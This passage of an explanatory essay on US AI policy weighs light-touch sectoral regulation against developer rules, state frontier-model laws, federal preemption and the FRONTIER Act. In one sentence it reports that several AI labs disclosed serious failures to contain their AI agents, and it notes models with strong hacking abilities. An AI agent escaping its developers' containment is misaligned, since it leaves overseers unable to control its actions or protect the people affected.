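Mittelsteadt would have every agency review its statutes and announce which ones apply to AI. The White House budget office or another agency would then combine the results into a map of who regulates which uses. Congress would get a report on the gaps, overlaps and contradictions. The Commerce Department would publish the map for companies and open-source developers, many of whom can't afford lawyers to work out who regulates them.

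A 2020 executive order already told agencies to identify their powers over AI, but only 12% complied. Mittelsteadt blames the timing, weeks before President Trump left office, and the failure to specify who was responsible. This time he would give the job to each agency's chief AI officer and have Congress require it by law if the agencies failed to act again.

The proposal is sensible, but it weakens Mittelsteadt's earlier argument. In 2023 he and Skorup told the commission that suitable policies were "everywhere" in existing law. In 2024 he writes that the full list of authorities that apply to AI "remains unclear". Until someone compiles that list, nobody can know whether existing law is enough. He accepts that it may not be. The Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 900 medical devices that include AI under its ordinary rules, but its one-time approval doesn't suit software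 that keeps changing. He cites the agency's plan for a more flexible process as a model for other regulatory updates.

### Narrowing "critical infrastructure"

Many politicians who otherwise disagree about AI think government should protect critical infrastructure from it. Mittelsteadt accepts that the danger is real and calls government action here "likely and even warranted". Hackers shut down the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, causing queues for petrol, and in January 2024 the FBI reported that it had disrupted a Chinese operation to plant malware in American water, energy and transport facilities.

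Mittelsteadt objects to the legal term "critical infrastructure". The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines it as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Officials have since divided it into sixteen sectors, which include perfume, vehicle paint, casinos and shared vans. A wide definition made sense after September 11, when the purpose was to share information about threats, but it makes much less sense as the basis for regulation. For example, Mittelsteadt shows that an AI bill introduced by Senators Thune and Klobuchar in 2023 could have covered driverless taxis, factory automation and the cooling systems of data centres, though most people regarded it as narrow because it focused on critical infrastructure.

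Mittelsteadt's claim that critical infrastructure makes up more than half the US economy is doubtful. He adds chemicals at 25% of GDP, commercial facilities at 20% and healthcare at 17.4%. Chemical manufacturers produce only a few percent of GDP, so the 25% must include industries that merely use chemicals, and some of those probably belong to the other two sectors as well. His argument doesn't need the figure, because the examples of perfume and casinos are enough to show that a bill can reach much further than its sponsors think.

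Mittelsteadt wants Congress to write a short list of systemically important infrastructure, an idea he takes from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created. He argues that an agency drawing up the list on its own could keep adding to it. A short list would also show officials what to protect first. Calls to expand what counts as critical infrastructure have continued, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points to the vulnerability of AI infrastructure to attack. The two positions are partly compatible, since a short list could include the largest data centres and leave out casinos.

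### Where he wants more government

Most of the brief is about giving agencies more resources. One example is the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software security flaws run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Engineers use it every day to check whether their systems are exposed. By 2024 it had a growing backlog because it had too few staff and too many new flaws to record. Mittelsteadt wants Congress to fund it properly. A better database helps against attackers whether or not they use AI, so the money is useful even if predictions about AI turn out to be wrong. To support his case, he writes that language models caused a 1,265% rise in targeted phishing in 2023, but he gives no source for the number and no evidence that the models caused the rise.

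He also wants the federal cybersecurity agency to monitor how widely organisations use particular open-source components. The agency estimates that 96% of code bases contain open-source software, and one flaw, Log4Shell, affected 94% of cloud environments. He proposes paying for students' AI education in return for federal service, offering prizes for forensic tools, and funding regular surveys of how businesses use AI. He would also let the government's AI Safety Institute study problems such as AI-related cyberattacks as they arise. He doesn't estimate the cost of these proposals.

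This is a considerable change from 2017. Thierer and colleagues worried about "possibly uninformed commissars" who might halt promising work, and held that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Mittelsteadt shares their dislike of rules made in advance, but he sees that someone has to address those problems later, and that an agency without engineers or data will do it badly. He would rather have informed officials than none, which is also why he wrote the guide.

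Mittelsteadt's proposals would leave almost all the work to government. Agencies would review their laws, hire people, collect data and repair their databases. None of his eleven options would require the companies that build the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities, report accidents or show anyone their safety plans.

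## The case for rules on AI developers, and what US policy has done

Developer rules apply to the companies that build the most capable models, before anyone has misused one. People who favour them think conduct rules take effect too late against some dangers. If a new model can break into a bank's computers, it has that ability from the day its training ends. Until release, only the developer can test for it or invite others to. Once the model is public, an attack could be over before any agency opens a case.

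In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks AI may need serious federal regulation within ten years and possibly within two. An agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so he wants Congress to begin before there is an emergency. He also points out that a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law.

Another argument for rules is that they make developers bear the cost of precautions at first, though the Institute for Law & AI explains that developers usually pass it on to customers. If the law waits for harm, the victims bear the loss first and then have to sue, and many never will, because each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The institute doesn't recommend either approach. It warns that lawmakers who try to prevent harm have to predict it, and may write rules too broad for a technology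 with so many uses.

Some harm also happens without a dishonest user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed serious failures to contain their AI agents, according to the institute (LawAI, 2026).

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier object to how supporters of light-touch regulation frame the choice. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they attribute the campaign against state rules to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". They ask whether the freedom of a few near-monopolies to profit matters more than other people's freedom to demand protection. The wording is loaded, but they have a point. A legislator who assumes every rule slows innovation will ask how little regulation is safe and may overlook who benefits from AI and who bears the risks.

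All these writers are answering the light-touch approach or particular bills. None of them is reviewing Mittelsteadt's guide.

### Does existing law reach far enough?

The libertarian Reason Foundation argues in *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* that governments should enforce existing laws rather than single out AI. The Federal Trade Commission's actions have since given this view some support. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission needed no AI statute for this because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

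That power works best when a company has made a promise. If a developer says it tests every model for dangerous abilities but doesn't, the commission has a fairly ordinary case of deception. It would have a harder case against a developer that promised nothing, or that ran a dangerous model only inside its own offices. A law requiring companies to publish their safety plans would therefore help the commission use its existing powers.

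Government action under existing law can also be much harsher than a duty to publish a safety plan. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. In practice, Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He doesn't say whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials improvised it with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

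Utah offers a better example for the sectoral approach, because physicians supervise a medical use of AI and do so less closely as evidence comes in. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

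The reviewers will find common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake among the first 500 patients is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The risk of missing rare mistakes is tolerable for acne cream. Reviewing the first 500 cases would be a poor way to look for rare but disastrous behaviour in a general-purpose model, though that is not the Utah pilot's purpose.

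Existing law seems to be enough for many uses of AI, sometimes with an adjustment like Utah's. The case that it is enough for the most capable models is much weaker.

### Learning from use or testing first

Mittelsteadt's 2024 brief relies on a technology's diffusion to expose its dangers. Anthropic, however, found a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability by testing the model before general release, when hardly anyone else could have found it. In April 2026 the company therefore restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

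The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had good grounds for caution, though outsiders couldn't confirm the size of the overall advance. This is awkward for both sides, because people learned that the model was dangerous without a disaster, but the public had to rely heavily on the word of a company that decided for itself what to test and whom to trust with the results.

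Government testers can supply part of what is missing. The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos and an OpenAI model could help an unskilled attacker carry out extensive cyberattacks. The White House responded to Mythos with an executive order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities before release. The voluntary programme and the investment in public expertise both suit the light-touch approach. But looking for dangers before release is hard to reconcile with learning from wide use.

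Londono, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, where Mittelsteadt also works, argues in response for light regulation. He grants that more powerful models will carry additional risks, but thinks a government that tightens its rules now will probably tighten them again with each new model. Rigid rules could then stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits.

His worry is reasonable for a licensing system that bars companies from releasing a model without permission. It is weaker against a rule requiring developers to test for a few specified dangers and report the results. Anthropic's release also combined testing with use, since the selected organisations could learn from the model while most attackers had no access to it. The remaining disagreement is whether companies should be free to skip the testing, and it is hard to see why they should be when a model has abilities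 like those of Mythos.

### From California's veto to audits in Illinois

States have written the developer rules that Congress hasn't. California's SB 1047 would have gone furthest, requiring developers to take reasonable care against mass harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objection is close to the sectoral argument.

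A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Most bills on this subject define a frontier model by the number of calculations used to train it, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶.

| Law | Status | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, outside audits |
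| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
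| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

The trade publication The Paypers reported the details of New York's law in November 2026. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's law as the first state law to require such audits.

Much of this is compatible with a light-touch approach. Small companies are exempt from most of the duties, nobody needs permission to release a model, and officials get information they would otherwise lack. Bullock calls SB 53 light-touch "by design" and approves, but he also shows that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

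The laws depart from Mittelsteadt's principles by putting duties on developers because of the models they have built, before anyone has used those models to commit fraud or theft. Illinois departs further by requiring an outsider to check the company's work. The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours a federal moratorium on state AI laws, has criticised audit provisions in New York's RAISE bill, arguing that qualified auditors are scarce and long waits could slow new products. Bullock worries that audits in Illinois may be too lenient. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them. An audit could be both slow and too lenient.

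### Should Congress override the states?

Many light-touch supporters want federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. They usually cite the number of bills as evidence. Adam Thierer, the lead author of the 2017 Mercatus paper, now works at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he cited more than 1,000 pending measures and warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". His figure overstates the burden, because most bills fail. The Institute for Law & AI counts over 1,200 bills in 2025 and almost 150 that became law, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decisions. Kak and Myers-West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, say that the complaint about a burdensome patchwork "is not grounded in fact". That goes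 too far, because almost 150 new laws in a year must impose some burden.

In 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. O’Donoghue (2025) wrote in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* that the moratorium would have eliminated virtually all state and local AI policies. Thierer supported the idea and stressed that states could still pass technology-neutral rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July.

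Under the moratorium, Congress would have replaced state AI laws with almost nothing. In a LawAI post, Bullock compares the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which preempted state laws on airlines' prices and routes while cutting federal regulation. Deregulation by preemption can be respectable policy, but Congress had decades of experience with airline regulation in 1978 and no comparable experience with AI in 2025.

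The Cato Institute has argued that AI is nearly always a matter of interstate commerce and so "an inherently federal issue". Mittelsteadt may not share this argument for preemption. His Cato biography also mentions interests in the adoption of new technology and international trade, which fit his earlier papers.

Dean Ball, who helped develop the October 2024 brief, joined the White House in 2025 and was the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan, released that July. The plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules, a much milder measure than the moratorium. Ball later published his own plan for preemption in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His career connects Mercatus with the White House, but it doesn't show that the guide influenced the Action Plan.

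### Preemption without a statute

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

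The White House followed with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, stress that the framework is nonbinding. In it, the White House asks Congress for targeted preemption and child safety measures, and warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. The framework is the part of federal policy closest to the light-touch approach. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no such power either.

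Colorado had already weakened its law under pressure from the administration. Its 2024 act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. The Justice Department and xAI sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the act with a milder one based on notices. No court had ruled by then, so the case did not establish that the administration could override state laws.

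### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that combined federal developer rules with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought its developer rules were the best anyone had proposed, but judged the draft harmful overall because it would preempt state laws. He expected courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A state law on children's chatbots could be struck down for the same reason if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

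The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is much narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would stop states from adding duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the use of AI and protect minors. This is close to the exchange Bullock had wanted, in which federal rules replace only the state rules on the same subject.

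The bill has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and have an annual audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the bill avoids Mittelsteadt's objection that nobody can certify a model as free of risk.

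The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 on a final one, which the Secretary could renew. This is the bill's clearest departure from the light-touch approach, but it comes with two protections that Anthropic didn't have in June. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

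A new Commerce official could raise the computing threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover them until Congress changed it, a weakness that has drawn less attention.

Senators have discussed stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. Supporters of preemption might get a national standard stricter than most of the state laws they objected to.

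The politics changed again in November 2026, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan now wants "floor preemption", in which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. That would suit EPIC better than the July bill, but it would do little for a company that wants a single set of rules. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits.
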